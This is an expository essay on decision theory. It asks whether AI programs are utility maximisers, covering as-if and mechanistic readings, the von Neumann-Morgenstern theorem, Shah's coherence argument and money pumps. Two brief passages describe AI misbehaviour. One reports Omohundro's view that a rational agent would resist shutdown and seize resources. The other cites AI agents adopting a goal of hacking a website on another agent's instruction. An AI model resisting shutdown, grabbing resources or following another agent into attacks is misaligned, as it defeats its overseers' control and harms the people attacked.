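# Utility maximisers as ideals and as mechanisms, and what "rational" can mean for a computer program

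## Two meanings of "utility maximiser"

In economics, decision theory and artificial intelligence, a utility maximiser is an agent that takes the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is a numerical measure of the agent's preferences. Economists model buyers and firms this way, and computer scientists have borrowed the model for programs. It is still in common use. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to join that field, describes two models of an AI agent. One is the utility maximiser, which revises its beliefs by Bayes's rule (the formula for updating a probability on new evidence) before choosing an action. The rival model treats an agent as a predictor that also acts.

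Someone who calls a chess program a utility maximiser may mean that its moves fit a certain mathematical ideal, or that it has parts that represent possible futures, score them and pick the move by the score. A program's moves can fit the ideal without any such parts. *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, remarks that people argue for and against utility functions without saying what they mean by them, and it distinguishes several hypotheses. One is that the first artificial general intelligence will behave as if it were maximising some utility function. Another is that AI well beyond human level will do so more and more closely. Both hypotheses concern behaviour, so a person could accept them without believing anything about the AI's internal workings.

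Some definitions are needed before going further. An outcome is whatever an action may lead to: a state of the world, or a whole sequence of states. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with a higher number for a more preferred one. Since most actions can lead to several outcomes, a chooser also needs a score for the action itself. Expected utility supplies it by averaging. Multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, given the action, and add up the products:

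$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, u(o)$$

A 50% chance of an outcome worth 10, with an outcome worth 0 otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

Finally, a policy is the complete rule for what a system does after each possible history of inputs, including histories that never occur.

### Agent function and agent program

In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their standard university textbook on AI, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig distinguish the agent function from the agent program. The agent function, also called the policy, is the abstract mapping from every possible history of inputs to an action. In principle, an experimenter could write it out as a table by feeding the agent every history and noting each response. The agent program is the code that runs on a machine and produces those actions. Many programs can implement the same function, just as a printed table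 and a few lines of code in a pocket calculator can give the same square roots.

Their running example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It senses which square it is on and whether there is dirt there. If there is dirt, it sucks; otherwise, it moves to the other square. This behaviour can be written as a three-line program, but a table listing the action for every possible history would need more than 10^600 rows for a lifetime of 1,000 steps, because there are four possible inputs at each step.

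Russell and Norvig call an agent rational if, for each history of inputs, it selects the action expected to score best on a performance measure, given those inputs and its built-in knowledge. The performance measure is an external score that the designer chooses. Suppose it awards one point per clean square per step, the layout is known in advance, and clean squares stay clean. Then no other agent has a higher expected score than the three-line program, so the program is rational, although nothing in it assigns a number to a clean floor. If the measure also subtracts one point per move, the same code is irrational, because it keeps moving between two clean squares until its time runs out. Rationality in this sense depends on the policy, the measure and the environment, so one cannot determine it from the code alone.

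The chapter also describes a design that does contain numbers. A utility-based agent has a model of its environment and a utility function, and it chooses the available action with the highest expected utility. Russell and Norvig describe this utility function as essentially an internal copy of the performance measure. If the two agree, an agent that maximises its utility function is rational by the performance measure. The design helps where a goal alone gives no guidance, for instance when a taxi has to trade speed against safety, or when an agent has several goals and can't be sure of achieving any of them. But Russell and Norvig stress that it is only one way to be rational, and they cite their earlier vacuum cleaner example as proof. Both meanings therefore appear in the chapter, where any rational agent must behave as if it had a utility function and some agents actually have one.

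### Four programs and one gamble

Suppose a program only accepts or refuses gambles. Each offer is a choice between a sure payment and a chance at a prize, both in points, and the utility of an outcome is its number of points. The program is offered either a sure 4 points or a 50% chance of 10.

An explicit maximiser chooses by computing and comparing the utilities of its options. Offered a certain utility of 4 or a 50% chance of 10, it multiplies 10 by 0.5, compares the resulting 5 with 4, and gambles. Another program has a table with one entry, "gamble", which it outputs whatever the offer. It makes the same choice, and so does a neural network, a large set of numerical weights that a training process has adjusted until the outputs scored well. Anyone who sees only this choice cannot tell the three apart.

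If the prize drops to 6, the gamble is worth 3, so the explicit maximiser switches to the sure 4, while the one-entry table still outputs "gamble". The maximiser switches even though the outcomes keep the same ranking (prize, sure payment, nothing), because expected utility depends on the sizes of the numbers as well as their order. What the network does depends on its training. If every training offer had a prize of 10, the weights may encode only the one-entry table. If the offers varied, the network may track the product of prize and probability, at least over the range that training covered.

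No series of offers would reveal the mechanism, because different programs can give the same answer to every offer. Suppose payments and prizes are whole numbers from 0 to 100, and probabilities are whole percentages. There are then 101 × 101 × 101 = 1,030,301 possible offers, and a programmer can run the explicit maximiser on every one and store the answers in a table. A program that looks up answers in this table has the same agent function as the explicit maximiser but a different agent program, since it doesn't multiply or compare anything. The multiplication took place once, when the programmer filled in the table, and plays no part when the lookup program responds to an offer.

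The two programs differ in how much work it takes to edit them, as opposed to changing the offer. Suppose a cautious designer wants the utility of an outcome to be the square root of its points. In the explicit maximiser, this is a one-line change. The original gamble now has an expected utility of 0.5 × √10, about 1.58, compared with √4 = 2 for the sure 4 points, so the program takes the sure 4. In the complete table, the designer has to work out every entry again. Russell and Norvig observe the same difference in their automated taxi, which needs only a new destination if its program stores the destination as a goal, but needs new rules if the program consists of rules about when to turn.

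Such a table can also be too large to build. A million rows fit easily on a phone, but the corresponding table for chess would have at least 10^150 entries by Russell and Norvig's estimate, and the observable universe has fewer than 10^80 atoms. A program that plays chess well against all comers must therefore be computing something, though not necessarily expected utility. Exact maximisation usually takes too much computation, so some theorists ask instead for bounded optimality, which means being the best program that a given machine can run.

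### The Platonic and the mechanistic reading

On the Platonic reading, "utility maximiser" names an abstract ideal, which a system meets to the degree that its behaviour fits it, just as a wheel can be more or less circular without having a circle as one of its parts. On this reading, the complete table is exactly as good a maximiser as the explicit one, because they make the same choices on all 1,030,301 offers. Both are as-if maximisers, meaning that some utility function describes their behaviour, whatever happens inside them.

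On the mechanistic reading, a utility maximiser is a system with inner parts that represent outcomes, score them and select actions by the score. The explicit maximiser qualifies. The complete table does not, despite its perfect record, because it contains no scores. Whether the network qualifies cannot be determined from its choices alone.

The Platonic reading has two uses, which people confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes expected utility as a theory of how people should decide from expected utility as a theory of how they do decide, which is how classical economics often uses it. *Decision Theory*, another encyclopedia article, states that the normative theory is a way to assess what procedures produce and does not supply a procedure to follow. Rational decision makers "merely act as if" they maximise expected utility,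 and need not even have the concept.

The two uses lead to different conclusions when a program's behaviour departs from the ideal. The one-entry table, for example, gambles when the prize is 6. A judge who holds it to the standard of maximising points will say that it chose badly and gave up one point on average, while an observer who had described it as a maximiser of points has to say that the description was wrong.

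Unlike the judge, however, the observer can try a different utility function, such as one that gives 1 to any outcome in which the program has gambled and 0 to the rest. This function fits the program's behaviour perfectly. Every behaviour fits some utility function, so a fit alone is easy to achieve. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) gives the limiting case of a constant utility function, which assigns the same number to every outcome. Modelling something as maximising a constant produces no false predictions, but also no informative ones.

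The mechanistic reading is true by construction when an engineer writes a utility function into a program's code. *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, another LessWrong post, grants that utility functions are a good model for someone designing an AI, who wants a predictable system with stable preferences, but says they are a bad model for beings without those traits. Nobody writes the parts of a trained network by hand, so what is inside it remains an open question.

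### Crystal spheres and bridges

LessWrong users argued about these two readings in 2010, without using the names, under the post *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*. The post describes a traveller dying in the desert, whom a perfect predictor will rescue only if he is going to pay one cent afterwards. Two theories explain the payment equally well. One is that the traveller's utility function gives weight to the rescuer's gain. The other is that he cares only about himself but has a way of deciding that lets people survive such situations. The behaviour is the same under both theories, though what produces it differs, and the comments unsurprisingly turned to whether people have utility functions at all.

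One commenter said that people do not maximise utility on any definition that isn't badly strained. They mostly act to keep their perceptions, including their own feelings, within tolerable limits. The opposing side replied that a utility function can model any computable agent, because any existing model of the agent can be wrapped in one. If utility is defined as minus the amount by which perceptions overshoot their limits, then someone who acts to keep them within those limits is a utility maximiser. Someone then objected that such a model is only a giant look-up table and therefore no longer a useful abstraction.

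The critic compared utility models to the old astronomy in which crystal spheres carried the planets. Such models may have a Platonic purity, the critic wrote, but they don't describe what actually happens and must be heavily adjusted to predict it. The reply was that a model need not resemble the inside of what it models, since engineers rely on computer models of bridges even though the models are made of bits rather than atoms. The critic answered that a tool that can model anything favours no prediction over any other. On this view, a utility function takes more bits to predict a person than a description in terms of interests and tolerances, just as crystal spheres take more bits to state than Newton's theory does for the same predictions.

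The reply about the bridge correctly answers the complaint that people do not work like economic agents on the inside, since a description of their behaviour does not imply that they do. It does not answer the complaint about length. The defenders said that a wrapped model need not be much longer than the shortest model available. The critic compared this to praising a file format for storing the same information in only a few more bytes. The critic's argument is stronger here, because if the wrapper adds a little length and nothing else, all the predictions come from the model inside it.

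But the result does not carry over to every system, so whether a utility description is worth having must be checked for each one. The critic asserted that tolerances describe people more briefly than a utility function does, but the exchange includes no bit count to support this. For the complete table of gambles, the utility description is plainly shorter, because "maximises expected points" replaces a million rows. For the one-entry table, "always gambles" is already as short as a description can get, and a utility function would only make it longer.

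### What could decide between the readings

Theorems bear mainly on the Platonic reading. They can establish that preferences of a certain form admit a utility function, but not what machinery produces those preferences. A commenter under *What are we assuming about utility functions?* pointed out that the theorems underpinning expected utility require only that an agent act as if it inferred probabilities and then chose the option with the highest expected value. The agent does not need separate modules for inferring and choosing. The commenter's example was the Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements.

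Experiments on choices can show how far the fit extends. Cutting the prize from 10 to 6, for example, detected the one-entry table, but it could not have detected the complete table. For larger problems, where no complete table is possible, a good fit over many unfamiliar inputs is evidence of some general computation, but not of any particular one.

Establishing the mechanistic reading requires examining the program's internals. With the gambling network, a researcher would search its internal activity for a quantity that rises and falls with expected points, overwrite that quantity, and see whether the choice flips. If it doesn't, the quantity was present but did not affect the choice. Even a flip would not settle whether the quantity is a utility score. Suppose the network adds the logarithm of the probability to the logarithm of the prize, and compares the sum with the logarithm of the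 sure payment. As long as none of the numbers is zero, it ranks the gamble and the sure payment as expected utility would, and so chooses exactly as the explicit maximiser does, but it never computes an average.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that both routes have this kind of problem. Behavioural measures depend on how the researcher formalises goals and agents, and mechanistic measures depend on what the internal states mean. Neither can easily distinguish a goal from a more specific version of it, such as "points" from "points in the kinds of offer that appeared in training".

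Observations of agents at work are also evidence, the least controlled kind but the closest to what worries people. *Math for AI safety* cites the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the site after another AI agent gave it to them. The paper argues that it is increasingly useful to predict such agents by describing their goals and beliefs. That supports using the Platonic reading as a description, but an agent could be predictable in this way whether or not anything in it scores outcomes.

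## Why every program fits some utility function

Every behaviour, even that of a robot that only twitches, fits some utility function, because whoever chooses the function can also choose what counts as an outcome. The best-known theorem about utility functions, by contrast, starts from preferences among gambles over a fixed set of outcomes, and it supplies a function only if those preferences meet four demanding conditions.

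### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the theorem in 1944, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) restates it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The theorem starts with a finite set of outcomes. A lottery assigns each outcome a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. A sure thing is a lottery in which one outcome has probability 1. Any two lotteries p and r can be mixed into a lottery written αp + (1−α)r, in which the agent plays p with probability α and r otherwise.

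Write p ≿ q if the agent finds p at least as good as q. If the reverse doesn't hold, the preference is strict, written p ≻ q. If both hold, the agent is indifferent. The theorem has four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, p ≿ q or q ≿ p. The agent can compare everything.
- Transitivity: if p ≿ q and q ≿ r, then p ≿ r. Preferences that run in a circle expose their owner to money pumps, series of trades that each look acceptable and together leave the owner worse off.
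- Continuity: if p ≻ q ≻ r, then there are numbers α and β strictly between 0 and 1 such that αp + (1−α)r ≻ q ≻ βp + (1−β)r. A good enough chance of the best lottery, with the worst as the alternative, beats the middle one, and a poor enough chance doesn't.
- Independence: for any r, and any α above 0 and up to 1, p ≻ q if and only if αp + (1−α)r ≻ αq + (1−α)r. Mixing the same third lottery into both sides leaves the ranking as it was.

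The continuity axiom needs strict preferences. Li's version requires only that p be at least as good as q, so q may be p itself. The axiom then implies that some mixture of p with something worse is better than p, which contradicts independence. Together, Li's versions of the two axioms can hold only for an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries. A computer can check that a proof follows from its axioms, but not whether the axioms are the intended ones.

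Real preferences can violate any of the four. Take a program that first minimises the chance of a crash and uses points only to break ties. It ranks 10 points above 4 points, and 4 points above a crash. But it prefers a sure 4 points to any mixture of 10 points and a crash, however small the risk, so it violates continuity. People often violate independence. Many choose a sure 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000, but a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000. The second choice is the first with a 75% chance of nothing mixed into both options, so independence requires the same ranking in both. *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Meacham and Weisberg, 2011) cites experiments in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reliably found violations of this type.

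For preferences that satisfy all four axioms, the theorem establishes that there is a utility function u on the outcomes such that

$$p \succsim q \iff \sum_{x} p(x)\,u(x) \;\ge\; \sum_{x} q(x)\,u(x)$$

Conversely, preferences that rank lotteries by expected utility satisfy the axioms. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026) formally prove both directions in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*.

One way to prove the theorem is to build u from the preferences. The best outcome gets utility 1 and the worst gets 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for sure and taking a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. Continuity ensures that such a p exists. Independence then allows the theorist to replace each outcome in a lottery with its equivalent gamble, leaving only the best and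 worst outcomes. The agent prefers whichever lottery now has the higher chance of the best outcome, and this chance is the lottery's expected utility.

The gambling program that maximises expected points is indifferent between a sure 4 points and a 40% chance of 10, so 0, 4 and 10 points get utilities of 0, 0.4 and 1. The cautious version, which maximises the expected square root of points, is indifferent when the chance of 10 is about 63%, so 4 points get a utility of about 0.63.

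The choice of 0 and 1 for the two ends was arbitrary. If u represents the preferences, so does v = au + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. Mathematicians call this uniqueness up to positive affine transformation. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. Multiplying 0, 0.4 and 1 by 10 gives 0, 4 and 10, which represent the same preferences. Squaring these gives 0, 16 and 100, which keep the order but represent a different agent, one that values the middle outcome the same as a 16% chance of the best outcome and an 84% chance of the worst, where the original agent required a 40% chance of the best.

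The theorem applies regardless of how the agent arrives at its choices, so the complete table of gambles gets the same utility function as the explicit maximiser. The theorem is also not advice to maximise expected utility, because an agent that satisfies the axioms already does so, and an agent that violates them has no utility function of this kind to maximise.

### Eight histories of a twitching robot

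Every program can count as a maximiser of some utility function, even though preferences can fail the axioms. AI safety researcher Rohin Shah shows how in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). In his construction, outcomes are whole histories, including the program's own actions. At each step, the utility function assigns 1 if the action is the one the program's complete policy prescribes after the history so far, and 0 if it isn't. The program scores 1 at every step, and any program that departs from the policy scores less, so the original program maximises this utility function.

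A simpler utility function that works just as well assigns 1 to every complete history in which the program acts throughout as it actually would, and 0 to all others.

Suppose a robot twitches three times, left (L) or right (R), and its clockwork always produces left, right, left. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible histories:

| History | All-or-nothing utility | Step-by-step utility | Net movement, if each twitch shifts the robot one place |
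|---|---|---|---|
| LLL | 0 | 2 | 3 left |
| LLR | 0 | 1 | 1 left |
| LRL | 1 | 3 | 1 left |
| LRR | 0 | 2 | 1 right |
| RLL | 0 | 1 | 1 left |
| RLR | 0 | 0 | 1 right |
| RRL | 0 | 2 | 1 right |
| RRR | 0 | 1 | 3 right |

The robot's actual history, LRL, has the highest utility in both columns, so the robot perfectly maximises both functions. A robot built to twitch right three times would get its own function, with the 1 in the bottom row. The theorist has to know what the robot does before writing down each function, so the function predicts nothing the theorist didn't already know.

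A program still fits some utility function when its environment involves chance. Suppose a lamp is randomly on or off before each twitch, and the robot twitches left when it is on and right when it is off. Each of the three steps now has two lamp states and two twitches, so there are 64 possible histories. The robot follows its rule throughout in eight of them, one for each lamp sequence. If those eight have a utility of 1 and the other 56 have a utility of 0, the robot's expected utility is 1, the maximum, however the lamp behaves. A robot that tosses a fair coin for every twitch could produce any of the original eight histories, so it maximises expected utility only if all eight have the same utility. The utility function is then constant again, and can't be used to predict what the robot will do.

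Shah explains why this doesn't conflict with the theorem. Most of the axioms concern lotteries. In a deterministic world, where each action leads to one known history, the axioms require only that preferences be transitive. An observer who sees the robot produce one history can rank that history above the rest, and the ranking is transitive. Preferences among lotteries over whole histories could have violated continuity or independence, but they never show up in the robot's behaviour, so the observer can fill them in freely.

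The construction comes up in an argument about AI. Some writers reason that a very capable AI would appear coherent to us, that a coherent agent is an expected utility maximiser, and that such maximisers are dangerous. Shah replies that the second step establishes too little. A robot that constantly twitches is an expected utility maximiser, and so is an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", but neither seems to have a goal. There is also no particular way to exploit them, and it is hard to see what exploiting the twitching robot would mean, since it doesn't seem to want anything.

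Shah's answer to the objection that these agents aren't intelligent is that such an agent might contain a part that predicts the future very accurately but has no influence on its actions. Shah agrees that nobody would build one, but an argument that relies on what people would build no longer rests on the theorem alone. Another suggestion is to define an agent's preferences as the choices it would make between histories if it had plenty of time to think, but the same definition can be applied to a thermostat or a rock.

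### What utility may depend on

The construction works because the outcomes include the robot's own actions. Narrow the outcomes, and some behaviour no longer fits.

A robot starts at place 0 on a line of numbered places, with three units of energy and three turns. On each turn it can step left or right, which uses one unit, or stay where it is, which uses none. If utility depends only on the final place and the remaining energy, and more energy is always better at the same place, then no utility function fits a robot that steps left, steps back and then stays. It ends at place 0 with one unit, but it could have ended there with three by staying still throughout. A robot that steps left once and then stays does fit a utility function, such as the remaining energy plus a bonus of 5 for ending one place to the left of where it started.

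Without the condition on energy, utility would depend on the final place alone, and any robot with fixed movements would be a maximiser because the theorist could assign a 1 to wherever it ends up. Even with the condition, the clockwork twitcher is still a maximiser if each twitch uses one unit of energy and it has no option to stay still, because all eight of its histories then use the same energy.

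We can test the twitcher by starting it from different places. It moves left, right, then left, so it always ends one place to the left of where it started. From place 0 it ends at −1, although it could have reached −3. From place −2 it ends at −3, although it could have reached −1. A function of the final place that fits both runs must therefore give −1 and −3 the same utility. The same argument applies all along the line, so every odd-numbered place must have the same utility. Starting from odd-numbered places shows that the even-numbered places must also share one utility. The remaining functions can't be used to predict which place the robot will reach.

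Behaviour in situations that did not arise can thus constrain a utility function far more than one observed history does. A reviewer of Shah's post objected that the argument from histories works less well once someone specifies a system's full counterfactual behaviour, and Shah agreed that maximisation then has content. But it has content only if the same outcome can recur in different situations, as place −1 does here. If an outcome is a whole history, including the starting place and actions, then Shah's construction fits the complete policy, including its counterfactual behaviour.

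The same reviewer argued that limited resources are everywhere. Even a bacterium swimming in search of food has to use energy efficiently, and it would be informative even if a theorem applied to it turned out to be empirically wrong. Shah accepted this for particular systems, where it is often obvious what counts as a resource, and still objected only to the abstract argument from intelligence to danger, so the two positions are compatible.

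When a program's behaviour doesn't fit, the fault may also lie with the theorist's choice of outcomes rather than with the program. The robot that stepped left and came back may have been on patrol, checking the place to its left. In that case it did its job, and the theorist was wrong to leave the visit out of the outcomes. Shah points out that utility functions over snapshots of the world cannot capture everything people care about, and that there is no reason to assume an AI's utilities would be over snapshots. Restricting the outcomes gives the claim "this program is a maximiser" some content, but the theorist has to defend the restriction with knowledge of the program or its purpose.

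### Short descriptions and assumed goals

Ronny Fernandez accepted Shah's logic but thought it missed an important connection. He proposed that a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to model it as an expected utility maximiser. "Best" can mean needing the least computation. A person could predict a chess program's move by working through its code on paper, but asking which move helps it win takes less work. "Best" can also mean shortest, which turns the complaint about length in the 2010 exchange into a definition. By that test the clockwork twitcher, like the one-entry table, is a maximiser but not goal-directed, because a model of it as a maximiser has to contain both "left, right, left" and the machinery for maximising, which makes it longer than the sequence alone.

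Shah replied that if people use the definition to argue for danger, it would make harmless machines seem dangerous too. Many people without technical training can best predict a laptop by treating it as pursuing some goal, yet they needn't fear that it will take over the world. The easiest way to predict a system depends on who is predicting it. The length of the shortest program depends much less on the observer, since changing the programming language alters it by at most a fixed amount. Researchers have since built numerical measures of goal-directedness on related ideas.

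Brevity may not be enough either. Another critic suggested that one could probably find a fairly concise mathematical function that a neural network minimises whenever it computes an output. This function would compress the network's behaviour, but its terms would be weights and internal activity, so we would learn little from it about what the system brings about in the world. A short utility function is therefore evidence of a goal only if it scores the kind of outcomes a goal could be about, which is again a question of what utility may depend on.

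Vanessa Kosoy objected that Shah had refuted a claim his opponents were not making. In Kosoy's reading, they assume that an agent has goals and use the theorems only to conclude that expected utility is the right model for it. Shah replied that readers come away with the stronger claim, that the goals follow from the theorems, whether or not anyone intended it. Both agree that the theorems describe how an agent with goals should choose, but don't establish that a given program has goals. Kosoy added that even the weaker claim is worth little without further constraints, and concluded that theorists should look for better assumptions about goal-directed agents.

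Shah does expect goal-directed behaviour, most of the time, from a program that explicitly represents a utility function and maximises its expected value, because a function that someone has to write down must be relatively simple, and simple functions tend to describe goals. This reasoning doesn't apply to a program that only behaves as if it maximises utility, since its utility function may exist only in a theorist's description of it.

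### Does the program have the utilities?

Even if a short utility function over sensible outcomes fits a program, it is a further question whether the program has those utilities. Philosophers and economists have long disputed the same question about people. Realists hold that utilities are real features of a mind, which choices reveal more or less well, while constructivists hold that utilities only summarise preferences. Easwaran's *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* describes two orders of explanation that go with these views. Naive decision theory starts with probabilities and utilities and derives what to prefer, while standard decision theory starts with rational preferences and constructs the probabilities and utilities from them. Easwaran defends a version of the naive theory.

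Economists call the constructivist view behaviourism and the realist view mentalism. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who defend what they call "mindless economics", hold that two theories with the same implications for choice are equivalent. By that standard, "it multiplies and compares" and "it looks up the answer" would be the same theory of a program whenever the answers agree. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) reply that Gul and Pesendorfer confuse the evidence for a theory with its content. Archaeologists, for example, use the pots they dig up as evidence for theories about how people lived. New kinds of evidence can also become available, as they did with the microscope. This reply is even stronger for programs than for people, because an engineer can open the code and change a line.

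Dietrich and List treat the mind as a level above physiology, and they don't want to replace talk of minds with talk of brains. The corresponding level in a computer would be the algorithm, so a mentalist could say that the explicit maximiser has the same utilities on any chip that runs it.

The line between the two camps may be less sharp than this suggests. Clarke, in *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* (2020), argues against Dietrich and List that functionalist hypotheses, which define a mental state by the role it plays, reduce to hypotheses about dispositions to turn inputs into outputs. If so, there is as much reason to attribute utilities to the complete table as to the explicit maximiser. A mentalist about programs can reply that the parts of the two programs have different dispositions, since the programs respond so differently to an edit. That is a real difference,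 but it is still a difference in what happens when someone intervenes.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given, but later theorems, such as Leonard Savage's from 1954, derive both probabilities and utilities from preferences. Lyle Zynda's *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000) points out that the same preferences are also compatible with degrees of belief that violate the laws of probability, provided the agent combines them with utilities by a rule other than expected utility. This is a problem for anyone who wants to infer an agent's beliefs from its preferences.

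Suppose the gambling program instead stores the square of each probability, so that a 50% chance becomes 0.25. The stored numbers for heads and tails then add up to 0.5 instead of 1. The program multiplies the stored number by the square of the prize and compares the result with the square of the sure payment. For a 50% chance of 10 against a sure 4, it compares 25 with 16 and gambles. With a prize of 6, it compares 9 with 16 and takes the sure payment. It makes the same choice as the explicit maximiser on every offer. Elliott, in *Realism and representations in decision theory*, asks when such alternatives are different psychological models and when they are only different notations for the same one. A realist needs an answer to explain what it means for the program to "really" contain probabilities, whereas a constructivist can call both descriptions correct.

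Meacham and Weisberg argue that something can fit a description without being what it describes. A bank machine can be represented as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but it isn't one. Their main example is Sherlock Holmes, who begins as an expected utility maximiser. A blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and believes that a certain action would do it, but he still prefers the action that keeps her safe. Because his preferences are unchanged, the theorem assigns him the same utilities as before, even though they no longer describe his mind.

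A programmer can build something close to this Holmes in two lines of code. The program stores minus the number of points and chooses the option with the lowest average. It behaves exactly like a maximiser of points, although its stored number falls as points rise. It would be strange to insist that this program "really" hates points, because the stored number is used only for choosing, where the minus sign cancels out. The sign would matter if a second part of the program used the same number as a measure of success when writing reports or setting new targets. The Holmes example is convincing for a similar reason, since beliefs and desires are connected to much more than choice, including, as Meacham and Weisberg note, emotion, perception and memory. Whether a program has utilities in the realist's sense therefore depends on what else it does with the numbers.

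Meacham and Weisberg argue that we need a further assumption to conclude that the theorem's numbers describe an agent's mind. If that assumption is empirical, the evidence about people is against it. Many people will drive across town to pay $40 for groceries instead of $50, but not to pay $2,285 for a computer instead of $2,295. The theory can still fit these people if we say that they especially value proportionally large discounts, but if utility includes every habit and impulse in this way, it becomes whatever part of preference belief doesn't explain. The empirical assumption is true of some hand-written programs, but for a trained network it is a hypothesis to test.

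The alternative is to make the link true by definition, so that an agent's utilities are whatever numbers the theorem assigns. Any agent with utilities then maximises them automatically, so it makes no sense to ask whether it ought to, and nobody could call a program irrational for failing to. Meacham and Weisberg consider whether the theory might still require agents to have utilities. They answer that this would not help anyone choose, since every option maximises expected utility for some pair of probability and utility functions. The twitching robot would meet the requirement whether it went left or right.

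## Whether capable programs are pushed towards consistent preferences

Some programs have preferences that break the axioms, so no utility function over the outcomes in question represents them. According to the coherence argument, such programs should become rarer as AI grows more capable, because breaking the axioms costs them something. Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that self-improving systems will tend to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), makes a related case with examples about pizza toppings and hospital budgets. The core of the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

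1. A program that doesn't behave as if it maximised expected utility is open to avoidable losses. A series of choices, each acceptable to it, can leave it worse off in some way it cares about and better off in none.
2. Sufficiently capable programs avoid such losses.
3. So sufficiently capable programs behave as if they maximised expected utility.

Decision theorists call a strategy with an avoidable loss of this kind "dominated".

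In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture on his paper, Omohundro (2009) gives a reason to expect premise 2 to hold for AI in particular. Competition in markets and in nature only penalises weaknesses that rivals currently exploit. A program that examines its own code could look for every possible weakness and remove it before any rival exploits it, if the repair doesn't take too many resources. Omohundro thinks this process leads towards a rational economic agent. He also thinks such an agent would resist being switched off and take resources from others, even if its only goal were to play chess.

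### Three swaps for three coins

Suppose a program holds item A and 10 coins. It prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, each strongly enough to pay a coin for the swap. A trader offers B in exchange for A and a coin, then C for B and a coin, then A for C and a coin. The program accepts all three offers and ends up with A again but only 7 coins, and the trader can start over. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to assign A a higher number than itself.

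Circular preferences can cause losses even without a trader. In Omohundro's version, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis wastes time and energy driving in circles.

This simple pump works only on a program that considers one offer at a time. Suppose the program knows all three offers in advance, and knows that the trader will leave at the first refusal. It can then reason backwards. If it ever holds C, it will pay for A, so accepting C means ending up with A and 7 coins. It would rather keep B and 9 coins, so it plans to refuse the second offer. The first offer is then a choice between keeping A and buying B, and it buys B. It has paid one coin for something it prefers to what it had, although its preferences are still circular. Philosophers have designed more elaborate pumps for agents who know every offer in advance, but these depend on further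 assumptions about how such agents plan.

Yudkowsky also describes a money pump for violations of independence. Most people prefer a sure $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer the $5 million option when both probabilities are halved, to 50% and 45%. In the pump, such a person has a switch set to the $1 million option and is told that a coin will be flipped. Heads pays nothing, and tails gives the person whichever option the switch selects. Before the flip, the chances of winning are 50% and 45%, so the person pays a cent to move the switch to the $5 million option. If the coin lands tails, the choice is between a sure $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, so the person pays another cent to move the switch back, and has spent two cents for nothing. Here too, someone who foresaw the second payment could avoid the first.

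Yudkowsky concedes in a footnote that these examples are intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, not proofs. He names Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as the real argument for expected utility.

### The missing theorem

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley denies premise 1 and examines the theorems that writers on AI safety often cite to support it. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, Savage's theorem and a similar one by Bolker and Jeffrey connect axioms to utility functions without involving losses. Dutch book arguments (which describe sets of bets that guarantee a loss) and Cox's theorem constrain an agent's degrees of belief but not its preferences.

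Wald's theorem comes closest. It shows that a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possible set of circumstances a positive probability. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't show that an agent with incomplete preferences will suffer losses.

The remaining arguments are the money pumps. Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book gives a money-pump argument for each of the four axioms, but Thornley points out that the arguments for three of them assume the fourth, completeness. If completeness fails, so does most of the case for premise 1. Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro tried to derive expected utility from a lack of vulnerabilities alone. Omohundro ignored completeness, and so treated the absence of circular preferences as sufficient.

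Rohin Shah replied in the comments that coherence theorems do exist, and proved a small one. Suppose a program has a price for every switch between possible worlds, and nobody can profit by trading it through a series of switches back to the world it started in. If it would pay to move from one world to a second, and from the second to a third, it must demand payment to move from the third back to the first. For example, if it would pay 1 coin for each of the first two moves, it must demand at least 2 for the last.

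Thornley accepted the proof but answered that it only rules out circular preferences, which is much weaker than showing that the program maximises expected utility. The theorem also assumes completeness, as Shah had said, because the program has a price for every switch. By the end the two agreed that an agent with complete and transitive preferences must maximise expected utility or risk a dominated strategy, and that nobody has a theorem that drops the condition on preferences. They still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made an error, since Shah thinks that an English summary of a theorem can't list every assumption. For a forecast about AI, that disagreement matters less than whether capable programs will have complete preferences.

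### An egg and a wedding album

In Thornley's example of an incomplete preference, an agent compares a Fabergé egg (A), the egg plus one dollar (A+), and a long-lost wedding album (B). The agent prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either A or A+.

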